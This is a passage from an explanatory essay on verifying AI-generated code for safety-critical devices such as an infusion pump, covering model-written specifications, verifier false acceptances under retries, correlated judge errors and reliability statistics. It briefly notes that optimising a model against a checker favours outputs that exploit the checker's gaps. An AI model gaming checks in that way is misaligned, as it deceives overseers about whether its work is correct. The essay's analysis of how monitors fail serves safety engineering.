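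Half of these references had errors, but nobody's safety depended on them, and Lean's notation caused many of the errors. The models did better. For 159 of the 161 problems, Claude wrote at least one specification over three runs that it judged a valid reading. Sosso and colleagues inspected those judgements, but the CLEVER team did not review them.

### Specifications that models write

A harder test gave models less reason for confidence. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, took 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and asked models to write specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. They compiled each specification into a program and ran it on four kinds of example:

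- valid inputs, which the precondition should accept
- invalid inputs, which the precondition should reject
- right outputs, which the postcondition should accept
- wrong outputs, which the postcondition should reject.

Many of the examples came from "hacks", inputs that contestants designed to break one another's programs. Problems had more than 200 examples on average, and a specification counted as correct only if it gave the right verdict on every one.

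Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8 percent of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1 percent. Three models with downloadable weights scored between 21.5 and 25.5 percent, often because their specifications didn't compile. Without the wrong examples, GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 77 percent.

One specification was supposed to require two numbers with no common factor, but required only that they were not both even, so it accepted 3 and 6. Another checked that four sticks formed a rectangle, but not that it was the best rectangle available. Some left out guarantees about the input that a later proof would need, and some rejected correct answers.

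A model could solve a problem and still fail to specify the solution correctly. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that had only one right output for each input and for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification. The model wrote correct Python code for 153 of them. Its specifications also varied between runs. In three attempts at the whole benchmark, it specified 75.6 percent of the problems correctly at least once, but only 34.8 percent all three times.

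The makers of version A should therefore not accept a contract just because one run of a model produced it, or because the model approved it on review. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that the examples had shown to be wrong. The leading models have improved since this test, so current scores are probably higher. Contest problems are also often trickier than a dose limit.

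If version A's model writes the contract after seeing its own draft code, it may also turn a bug into part of the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) describes specifications that three models wrote for faulty C programs. People examined 150 of them and judged 41 correct. In 48 cases, the faulty code had misled the model.

### Ways to find a bad specification

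Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that the main obstacle to reliable AI-written code is now the gap between what a user means and what the program does. A request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or removing both, and a model will usually choose without asking. Lahiri wants models to help turn such requests into specifications that a machine can check, ranging from a few tests of ambiguous cases to full contracts with proofs, depending on how reliable the code has to be. But only the user can confirm that a specification is right, so every automatic check is only a partial substitute for asking the user.

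The most direct of these checks is Agarwal and colleagues' method of running the specification on good and bad examples. If engineers give the ceiling-only contract a request for 20 millilitres per hour and a result of 131, it accepts them, which reveals the missing line. Lahiri describes a specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong", for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, but not every shared element to be in the result, so an empty list always satisfied it. Automated tests with altered outputs found the gap.

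Examples reveal errors only in the cases somebody lists, and testers may forget to check the precondition. Nair and colleagues demonstrated this with a program that must return an integer greater than *x*. They wrote a correct postcondition but a precondition that no input could satisfy. The postcondition scored perfectly because it accepted every right output and rejected every wrong one, yet a proof that the program met this contract would have covered no inputs. They constructed this case deliberately and didn't measure how often models make the same mistake.

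Their wider study, of 350 Lean tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, also casts doubt on less demanding checks. Depending on the method and the benchmark, Lean accepted 69 to 96 percent of the attempted specifications as well formed, but a well-formed specification can still describe the wrong behaviour. Structural similarity to a reference was also a poor guide. A specification of integer square roots scored only 0.44 out of 1, although a proof showed it to be equivalent to the reference. Others scored 1 because the software had compared only fragments. Failing a check didn't necessarily mean that a specification was wrong either, since 357 of the 469 that didn't pass had run into errors in the testing software.

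*Mutation testing* starts from a correct program, makes small deliberate changes to it and checks whether the verifier rejects the changed versions. If the verifier accepts one, the contract may be too weak. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes MutDafny, a tool that does this for Dafny. In the dose-limit code, removing the comparison with the requested rate leaves `return (30 * w) / c`. The changed code still passes under the ceiling-only contract, so mutation testing would expose the contract's weakness.

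But mutation testing can't reveal a requirement that both the program and the contract omit, and *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) calls its own mutation score a proxy for completeness. The score can also be too low when a problem has several right answers, because a change to the program may replace one right answer with another, which a good specification will accept. The verifier may also reject a changed program only because it can't find a proof, which raises the score. In *Spec-Harness*, an empty specification scored 0.09 for this reason, when it should have scored zero.

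Engineers can also have several people or models write the specification independently and compare the results, which is how Sosso and colleagues found most of CLEVER's errors. The comparison won't reveal a misunderstanding that all the writers share. In that audit, three of the model-written specifications repeated the reference's error. In two cases, Claude also proved a specification equivalent to a flawed reference only because, for some inputs, no program could satisfy either one. A disagreement doesn't settle which version is right, but the manufacturer can then ask a clinician a precise question.

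TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, applies the same idea to code. It looks for inputs on which candidate programs disagree, and the user picks the correct result. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40 to 84 percent.

*Tracing* links each clause of the specification to a requirement. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a description into single requirements and writes tests for each. When a test fails, the system repairs only the clause linked to that requirement. Once all the tests pass, a model generates new ones meant to break the specification. On the VERINA benchmark, this raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 59.0 to 86.6 percent. Having the model only review and revise its own work raised the rate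 to 72.2 percent, and the same approach made a smaller model's results worse. But the tests' expected outputs came from a program written by a language model, so a misunderstanding in that program could spread to the tests and then to the specification.

Tracing also misses requirements that nobody wrote down. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small, contrived experiments with errors that only someone familiar with a field would recognise. In one, an aircraft was due for maintenance only when it had exceeded its limits on both flying hours and flights, although exceeding either should have been enough. Without a specification, AI reviewers caught such errors between 0 and 100 percent of the time, depending on how obscure the convention was. The dose limit involves a similar convention. Clinicians calculate some doses from a patient's actual weight and others from an ideal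 weight for their height, and the letter *w* doesn't show which the nurse should enter.

Certification standards require human review, and no automatic check replaces it. *AuXSpec* (2026) compared a review of 300 problems with attempts to prove theorems about them. It found 14 specification errors, nine of them through review alone. In those nine cases, a prover had already proved a theorem about the wrong statement. Reviewers missed two errors that the proof attempts exposed, and both methods found the other three.

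Reviewers also have to check corrections. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment* (2026), an expert found that five of 30 edits meant to improve a specification introduced incorrect claims. It is less clear how well ordinary programmers do this kind of checking. The title of *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) suggests they do it badly, and the paper notes that there has been little research on the question.

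### Mistakes that people can see and correct

Supporters of proofs can reply that these errors came to light because somebody had written the specifications down. If nobody states a program's requirement precisely, a misunderstanding of it stays hidden in the code or in a developer's head. Once the misunderstanding is written down, others can find it and correct it permanently. CLEVER is correcting its references for the next release, and changing one logical symbol repaired Lahiri's example. If an engineer adds the line `r <= q` to the ceiling-only contract, no later version of the code can exceed the requested rate, whichever model writes it. Adding a test also prevents an error from recurring, but only for the inputs in the test.

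This is a good argument for having a specification. It doesn't establish that accepted code is safe, because somebody still has to read the contract and notice the error, and a report that the code is "verified" may discourage them from looking. Contracts also aren't always easier to read than code: the full dose-limit contract is longer than the two lines it governs. The advantage is greater for complicated programs. A contract for sorting a list, for example, stays a few lines long however complicated the sorting program becomes.

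### Measuring the gap in safety-critical code

The evidence so far comes mostly from programming exercises, which are self-contained and have fairly complete descriptions. A pump's software responds to sensors, keeps time and shares memory with other programs. Lahiri lists the move from benchmarks to real systems among the open problems and asks what a postcondition would mean for code that responds to events. The gap between specification and requirement could be wider in safety-critical code, because more of the requirement depends on unwritten knowledge, or narrower, because specialists spend months reviewing the requirements.

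Researchers could use records of past faults to measure the gap between passing the check and meeting the requirement. They would collect the original requirements of pumps, flight controllers and braking systems, along with the faults found after release. Models and engineers would each write contracts from the requirements, without seeing the code or the fault records. A verifier would then check the faulty and repaired versions of the code against each contract. With a good contract, the faulty version should fail and the repaired one should pass. The size of the gap would be the share of faults that the contracts miss, weighted by the harm each fault could cause. Comparing models with engineers would show whether model-written contracts are worse than what manufacturers use now.

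Lahiri reports a similar result from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, where postconditions written by language models caught about one bug in eight. That figure is only a starting point, because the models were of GPT-4's generation and the projects weren't safety-critical.

Fault records include only the faults that somebody noticed. To estimate how many errors remain in a set of contracts, researchers could have two teams review them independently. If one team finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same, then

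estimated total = *a* · *b* / *m*.

Biologists use this formula to estimate the size of animal populations. In *AuXSpec*, review found 12 errors and proof attempts found five, including three that review also found, which gives an estimate of 12 · 5 / 3 = 20 errors in total. That would leave six that neither method found. With only three errors in common, the estimate is very rough. It is also too high if review and proof attempts tend to find different kinds of error. Two teams of engineers with the same training would be more likely to overlook the same errors, which would make the estimate too low. At least one of the teams should therefore include clinicians.

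## How often wrong outputs pass when the model may try again

A sound verifier still passes wrong code when the contract is too weak to rule it out. Test suites, simulators and language-model judges aren't sound, so they can also pass outputs that break the contract. If the system retries after every rejection, each new attempt is another chance for a wrong output to pass.

### The chance that an accepted output is wrong

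Suppose a model's outputs are wrong with probability ε. The verifier accepts a right output with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *b*. Each attempt has one of three results:

- right and accepted, with probability (1 − ε)*a*
- wrong and accepted, with probability ε*b*
- rejected, with the remaining probability.

After a rejection, the system tries again with the same odds, so rejections delay the result without changing what kind of output finally passes. The chance that the accepted output is wrong is therefore

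*q* = ε*b* / ((1 − ε)*a* + ε*b*),

and the average number of attempts is 1 / ((1 − ε)*a* + ε*b*). The table shows the results for a verifier that accepts 90 percent of right outputs and 1 percent of wrong ones.

| Model's error rate, ε | Average attempts | Accepted outputs that are wrong, *q* |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2.2 | 1.1% |
| 90% | 10 | 9% |
| 99% | 53 | 52% |

The verifier is the same in every row, so it has no single reliability apart from the model and the tasks. Writing the formula in terms of odds makes the reason clearer:

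*q* / (1 − *q*) = (ε / (1 − ε)) · (*b* / *a*).

This verifier divides the odds of an error by *a*/*b*, which is 90. That is plenty if the model is right half the time, but too little if it produces 99 wrong outputs for each right one.

The model's error rate stops mattering only if *b* is zero, as it is with a sound verifier and an adequate specification.

In the invented trial of version B, *q* was 0.9 percent. If errors were independent, 58 percent of eight-hour shifts would include at least one wrong rate.

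Version B has time for only about three attempts, but version A can run all night. If version A's makers replaced the proof checker with a test suite to save effort, a poor model could easily make the 53 attempts in the last row.

### Why late acceptances deserve suspicion

On a single task with fixed odds, an output accepted on the fifth attempt is as likely to be wrong as one accepted on the first. When tasks vary in difficulty, outputs accepted later are more likely to be wrong, because the easy tasks tend to finish early and later attempts are mostly at hard ones. Suppose the model errs 10 percent of the time on half the tasks and 99 percent of the time on the other half, with the same verifier as before. Then 1.3 percent of the outputs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 20 percent on the third and 49 percent on the fifth.

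*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that accepted solutions to mathematics problems were more often faulty when the model had needed more attempts. A small model, Qwen3-8B, answered each problem up to eight times, and a program accepted any solution whose final answer matched the reference. Three mathematicians then reviewed 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups of problems, without knowing which group a solution came from. They judged 28 percent faulty where the first two attempts included both a pass and a failure, 35 percent where the first pass came on the third or fourth attempt, and 49 percent where it came on the fifth to eighth. Some of the faulty solutions probably reached the right number through bad reasoning, which would matter less for a pump rate than for a proof.

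*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) is an early and clear statement of the general problem that resampling cannot correct a verifier's false acceptances. Models wrote short programs, each benchmark's standard tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of hidden tests checked the programs that passed. Accepted code from weaker models was wrong more often. For some models, accepted code was right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries would have let them match it.

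They also asked how many attempts a system should allow if right code earns one point, wrong code loses several, and returning nothing earns zero. When wrong code lost four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even if computing was free. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero. A wrong pump rate could do far more than four times as much harm as a right one does good, which is a reason to allow very few retries, although the fallback used when the system returns nothing has its own risks.

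The models in that study are now old, but the limit follows from the formula and applies to any model whose verifier sometimes passes wrong answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) extended the formula to tasks of varying difficulty and tested it on published results from many models. In one set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually produced at least one right answer for 98 percent of the problems, but its most common answer was right for only about 43 percent. More attempts made the model more likely to produce a right answer but did little to help the system identify it.

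A verifier can also make results worse when there is no time for a second attempt. When an agent had one attempt at each task in a software-repair benchmark, filtering its results through a language-model judge lowered the success rate from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because the judge rejected some correct repairs. The judge helped only when the agent could try again. Version B would be in the same position if a slow network left it time for only one attempt.

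### Better models make mistakes that are harder to catch

The acceptance rate for wrong outputs, *b*, also depends on the model. Iyengar compared 17 models on one of the programming benchmarks that Stroebl and colleagues used. The standard tests passed 1.5 percent of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent of those written by GPT-4o.

This is consistent with the finding that weaker models' accepted code is wrong more often. Suppose the weak model errs 90 percent of the time and the strong one 10 percent, and correct code always passes. By the formula, 12 percent of the weak model's accepted programs are then wrong, compared with 3.3 percent of the strong model's. The strong model's share is lower because it makes far fewer mistakes, even though each is 20 times as likely to pass.

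A likely reason is that better models get the ordinary cases right and fail on unusual ones, which tests tend to omit. One program that Stroebl and colleagues examined was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers.

A manufacturer that replaced the weak model with the strong one but kept the old value of *b* would expect 0.17 percent of accepted programs to be wrong, a twentieth of the true figure. Training or selecting a model against a checker also favours outputs that exploit the checker's gaps, which can raise *b* further.

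Verifiers that give a score instead of a verdict are easier to adjust. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 scoring models. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 passed the stronger model's wrong answers more often than the weaker model's. The difference disappeared when Iyengar gave each model a separate pass mark, at which 90 percent of its right answers passed. A test suite has no pass mark, so engineers have to write better tests.

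### When repeating the check helps

An obvious remedy is to check each output several times and accept it only if every check passes. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, worked out exactly what this achieves and costs. If each output gets *t* checks whose errors are independent, *a* becomes *a*^*t* and *b* becomes *b*^*t*, so

*q* / (1 − *q*) = (ε / (1 − ε)) · (*b* / *a*)^*t*.

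An accepted step takes an average of 1/*s* attempts and *t*/*s* checks, where *s* = (1 − ε)*a*^*t* + ε*b*^*t*. If a check uses *c* times the resources of an attempt, *n* accepted steps use an average of *n*(1 + *tc*)/*s* times the resources of one attempt. The chance that at least one of those steps is wrong is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

For the model that errs 99 percent of the time, one check leaves 52 percent of accepted outputs wrong, two leave 1.2 percent, and three leave about 0.014 percent. The average number of attempts rises from 53 with one check to 122 with two and 137 with three, because correct outputs also have to pass every check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that each additional check gives a true claim another chance to fail.

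Requiring only a majority of checks to accept an output tolerates some mistaken checks. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, considers checks that each accept a right output at least two-thirds of the time and a wrong one at most a third of the time. The majority verdict of *N* independent checks is then wrong with probability at most e^(−*N*/18). By this bound, 83 such checks bring the probability of a wrong verdict below 1 percent.

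The safest way to make errors independent is to put fresh randomness in the check itself. Freivalds' test, which Zhang and colleagues give as an example, checks whether a matrix *C* equals the product *A* · *B* without redoing the whole multiplication. It multiplies a random list of zeros and ones by *C*, multiplies the same list by *B* and then *A*, and compares the results. A wrong *C* passes at most half the time, whatever the mistake is, so its chance of passing 20 tests, each with a new random list, is less than one in a million.

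Randomly chosen test inputs work in a similar way, but their chance of catching a mistake depends on how many inputs it affects. If a dose-limit program is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, it passes 300 random tests about 5 percent of the time. If it is wrong on one input in a million, it will almost certainly pass. In either case, running the same 300 tests again does not improve the chance of catching the mistake.

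Zhao and colleagues tested part of their theory on GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026. The model did chains of 16 arithmetic steps, each using the previous result. It made an error in about 4.9 percent of steps. Without checks, it completed 51 of 100 chains correctly, close to the 45 expected from this error rate.

They then checked the result after every *k* steps and went back to the last good result if the check failed. A segment of *k* steps is entirely correct with probability (1 − ε)^*k*, so a chain of *n* steps costs, on average,

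(*n* / *k*) · (*k* + *c*) / (1 − ε)^*k*,

where the cost of one step is 1 and the cost of one check is *c*. Frequent checks cost more in themselves, but waste less work when one fails. The formula predicted that the cheapest interval would be 4 steps if a check cost as much as one step, 8 if it cost four times as much, and 16 if it cost sixteen times as much. The measurements agreed each time. In a separate comparison of methods, checking every four steps gave 99 correct chains out of 100, at the predicted cost.

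These experiments checked answers with an ordinary program that calculated the right answer exactly, so they support the cost formula for a perfect verifier but don't show how a fallible one behaves. In the same study, GPT-6 Astra worked through 70 chains of mathematics problems with a verifier that could err. Every step was correct in all 70 chains, compared with 64 when the model did each chain in a single call. But the checked version also split the work into steps and gave the model only the information each step needed, so the improvement may not be due to the verifier.

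### When checkers share the same blind spots

These gains from repetition disappear if the checks fail together. Suppose one wrong output in 100 passes every check and the rest always fail. The average *b* is still 1 percent, but repeating the check doesn't lower it. If right outputs still fail each check independently 10 percent of the time, requiring three passes instead of one raises the share of accepted outputs that are wrong from 52 to 58 percent for the model that errs 99 percent of the time. Extra checks help only if they reduce *b*, the pass rate for wrong outputs, by a larger factor than *a*, the pass rate for right ones.

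A simulator has this weakness too. Running it with different random seeds removes luck from the result, but if the simulated patient responds too weakly to the drug, every run will pass the same overdose.

Engineers once hoped that separate teams writing the same program would make independent errors. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 by running a million test cases on 27 programs that students at two universities had written from one specification. Most of the programs were very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, far more than independent failures would have produced, because people working separately had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

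Language models show the same tendency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to give the same wrong answers, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

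A different kind of judge may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for making decisions and found that many of their mistakes were the same. The study couldn't separate the possible causes, which included shared training data and unwritten grading conventions. Checkers are more likely to fail on different outputs if they work from different information, such as a flow sensor on the pump and a clinician who can see the patient.

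Iyengar measured the effect of repeated judging, using the verdicts of eight language-model judges on another model's answers. On the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one judgement with a majority vote of nine, each by a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent and of right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent. The extra judgements made almost no difference to the final results.

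On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right ones by 7 percent. With 64 candidate answers, success rose by 4.8 percentage points. Most of the judges rejected most wrong answers to these questions, so voting strengthened that tendency. Nobody could have predicted this from the judges alone, because voting among the same eight judges had opposite effects on the two benchmarks.

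Shared errors also undermine estimates of remaining mistakes that rely on agreement between models, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) warns.

### Choosing which error to limit

Raising a verifier's pass mark lets fewer wrong outputs through but can also reject more right ones. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built OSVerify, a verifier for research mathematics, where right solutions are rare and human experts check whatever passes. The researchers therefore capped the share of right solutions it could reject at between 0 and 10 percent and, within that limit, made it reject as many wrong ones as possible.

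OSVerify divides the work between a proposer and a validator, both language models. The proposer looks for errors in the whole solution and in smaller and smaller parts of it. The validator decides whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. One confirmed error is enough to reject the solution. Judging a specific objection was easier for the same model than judging a whole solution.

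| Wrong solutions rejected, when at most 5% of right ones may be | University competition problems | Research problems |
|---|---|---|
| Voting by repeated judgements | 38% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 58% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 90% | 62% |

These results come from gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model that the researchers chose so that the problems would exceed its ability. They set the pass mark using problems whose answers they knew, so it might not work as well on new ones. The improvement over voting is large, but even the trained version passed about 10 percent of wrong competition solutions and 38 percent of wrong research solutions. If nine in ten competition solutions were wrong, about half of the ones it accepted would be wrong. That error rate is acceptable if an expert reads each accepted solution, but not if the output directly controls a device such as a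 pump.

A pump needs the opposite limit. Its makers should fix the largest acceptable *b* and then make *a* as high as they can. Suppose version B used a scoring judge in addition to its monitor, and the two together could run with either of these settings:

| Setting | *a* | *b* | Accepted rates that are wrong | Decisions that end in the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 10% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
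| Strict | 50% | 0.01% | 0.002% | 16% |

The figures are for a model that errs 9 percent of the time and has three independent attempts. With the strict setting, wrong infusion rates are about 500 times rarer, but the pump alerts the nurse nearly twice an hour. Whether this makes patients safer depends on the fallback.

### Measuring the model's own mistakes

To find *q* for a system, its makers have to measure how often the verifier accepts the model's own wrong outputs, separately for easy and hard tasks. Planting mistakes in correct outputs is easier, but Zhao and colleagues found that their verifier responded differently to planted mistakes than to mistakes GPT-6 Astra had made itself.

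We can get these figures from the trial of version B. Its 11,000 proposals are divided below by type of patient. This division is also invented, but it adds up to the same totals as before.

| Blood pressure | Proposals that were wrong | Right proposals accepted | Wrong proposals accepted | Accepted rates that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 600 / 10,200 = 6% | 9,472 / 9,600 = 99% | 18 / 600 = 3% | 18 / 9,490 = 0.2% |
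| Slowly falling | 240 / 600 = 40% | 324 / 360 = 90% | 36 / 240 = 15% | 36 / 360 = 10% |
| Collapsing | 150 / 200 = 75% | 14 / 50 = 28% | 36 / 150 = 24% | 36 / 50 = 72% |

The overall figure of 0.9 percent doesn't describe any of these groups. For collapsing patients, the model is usually wrong, the 20 percent rule refuses many of the right proposals, and the monitor is worse at catching mistakes. Knowing only the model's higher error rate for these patients, 75 percent, wouldn't be enough to estimate *q*, because combining it with the monitor's overall acceptance rates (98 percent for right proposals and 9.1 percent for wrong ones) gives 22 percent, less than a third of the true figure.

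The makers also need someone to decide which proposals were wrong, and a language model can't yet do this reliably. Rao and colleagues had two language models review accepted solutions from the hardest group of problems. The models judged 24 and 13 percent faulty, whereas the mathematicians had judged 49 percent faulty. Clinicians would have to review the proposals for the pump, as they did in the trial. They should spend most of their time on the rare, difficult patients, since a random sample would contain few proposals for them.

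The makers could use these figures to decide when the model should not be used. If version B called the nurse at once whenever a patient's pressure collapsed, it would avoid 36 of the 90 wrong rates in the trial, but the nurse would receive 50 more calls over the 35 days of treatment.

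## Whether very low failure rates can be shown, and kept after a change

If the nurse had been called for every collapsing patient, the trial of version B would still have produced 54 wrong rates. Even if the makers improved the pump until a repeat of the trial produced none, the 10,000 decisions would cover only 833 hours. A limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour allows one failure in about 1,140 years.

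People who want to measure the reliability of the whole system have to close that gap. If testing can demonstrate the failure rates that safety requires, measurement is enough, and it also covers errors by the nurse, network faults and mistakes in the specification. Otherwise, the rest of the safety case has to come from proofs, containment or careful engineering, none of which directly gives a failure rate.

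### The rule of three

Suppose a pump makes *n* independent decisions, each with the same probability *p* of failing. The chance that none fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true probability is below *p*, the makers need so many trials that a pump failing at rate *p* would get through them all only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

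For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the *rule of three*. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 uses without a failure. For a rate of λ per hour, the chance of no failures in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*), and setting that chance to 5% gives λ ≈ 3/*t*. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour therefore takes about 30 million hours without a failure, and showing one below 10⁻⁹ takes about three billion, or 340,000 years. The failure-free trial of version B would show only that it fails less than once in about 280 hours.

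A single failure raises the 3 in the rule to 4.7, and two failures raise it to 6.3. If a pump failed once while being tested for a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, its makers would need 47 million hours of testing in total.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that this kind of confidence is easy to misread. It means that a system worse than the limit would rarely have passed the test. The probability that this particular system is better than the limit also depends on what people had reason to believe beforehand, so it may not be 95 percent.

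### The classic case against relying on tests

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, so waiting for one failure would take over a million years with a single copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

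They also examined two shortcuts, one of which is to repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years because each bug is rarer than the one before.

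The other shortcut is to have three teams write the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But somebody has to show that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and fail together at 10⁻⁷ per hour, a thousand times more often than independence would imply. At that rate, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure.

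The same difficulty arises with an LLM-verifier system. The makers of version B might want to multiply the model's error rate, one in 100, by the monitor's rate of missing errors, which would have to be about one in 1.2 million. To demonstrate the monitor's rate, they need to test it on 3.6 million wrong proposals without it accepting any. The model has to make 360 million proposals to produce that many mistakes, which is as many as the rule of three requires for testing the whole pump. Measuring the two parts separately therefore does not reduce the testing needed unless the makers can generate realistic mistakes artificially.

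Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. An assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees *t*₀ hours without a failure should expect a further *t* hours without one with probability

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure, so showing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours would take a billion hours of failure-free operation.

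Other evidence gives limited assurance. If a development method has produced an acceptable system in all *n* of its past uses, the same reasoning gives a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that it will do so again, or about 92 percent after ten successes. Littlewood and Strigini also warned that a proof may contain errors and that it applies to a model of the product rather than the product itself.

They didn't consider the targets absurd. At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years. At 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, a fleet of 10,000 pumps running continuously would still have almost nine dangerous failures a year.

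### When a computer can test faster than real time

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. Version B may be one, because it makes a decision every five minutes in use, but a computer can replay decisions as fast as the model answers. Testing 360 million proposals at three seconds each would take 34 years on one copy of the model, or less than two weeks on 1,000 copies.

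The harder part is finding suitable inputs and judging the results. Old records don't show how patients would have responded to version B's rates, so the makers would need a simulated patient whose own errors were rarer than the failures they were looking for. Clinicians who spent a minute on each proposal would need six million hours to judge them all. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that cheap computing had made very long tests possible but had shifted the doubt to the test equipment and the *oracle*, the means of deciding whether each result is right.

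Version A's dose limit has a perfect oracle for its specification, the contract. It also has only 300 million permitted combinations of inputs, so a computer can test them all and no statistics are needed. Running the tests on the pump's own processor would also check for errors introduced by the compiler.

### Combining a proof with a clean record

Bayesian inference lets an assessor start from earlier evidence, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate. People often choose these probabilities for convenience, and that choice can determine much of the conclusion. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives an example in which all failure rates start out equally likely. After 4,602 uses without a failure, the software has a 99 percent chance of handling the next 46. When only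 the probabilities of three broad ranges of failure rates were kept, and the worst was assumed within each range, the same claim required between 39,000 and 47,000 uses without a failure.

Their method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, asks only for beliefs that the assessor can defend. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than a goal *g*, and wants to show that it is below a less demanding limit *p*. The worst case consistent with that belief puts all the favourable probability exactly at *g* and all the rest just above *p*, where a clean record is least able to expose a bad system. After *n* uses without a failure,

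confidence = θ(1 − *g*)^*n* / [θ(1 − *g*)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*].

Suppose the makers of version A want to show that the dose limit fails in fewer than one infusion in 10,000. The proof, a review of the contract and a second proof checker make them 90 percent confident that it fails in at most one in a million. Setting the formula to 0.95 gives

*n* ≈ ln(19/9) / (*p* − *g*) = 0.747 / 0.000099 ≈ 7,500 infusions,

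where 19 is the odds for 95 percent confidence and 9 the odds for 90 percent. The rule of three asks for 30,000. If the makers started with only 10 percent confidence, they would need 52,000.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. To show that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the standard method requires 275 million miles without a death. A 90 percent prior belief that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers reduces the figure to 69 million, while a 10 percent belief raises it to 476 million.

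So a proof can reduce the testing by about three-quarters in this example, but at 10⁻⁷ per hour the makers would still need 7.5 million hours. No amount of testing can support a claim better than *g*. Failures also greatly increase the testing needed. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, one death raised the total to 3.9 billion miles, 16 times what the standard method required.

The 90 percent figure also needs a source. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the record of similar systems verified in a similar way. But in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. The errors in half of CLEVER's reference specifications are a reason not to assume 90 percent by default.

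### A certificate for a stated failure rate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a procedure for certifying AI systems statistically. A public authority first fixes the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs the certificate will cover. They regard this as a decision for society, like setting a speed limit. The developer then runs two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which need no access to the inside of the model:

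1. RoMA takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and creates many random variations of it.
2. For each variation, it records the highest confidence the model gives to any wrong answer.
3. It tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and rescales them if they don't.
4. If they fit, it uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would gain enough confidence to count as a failure.
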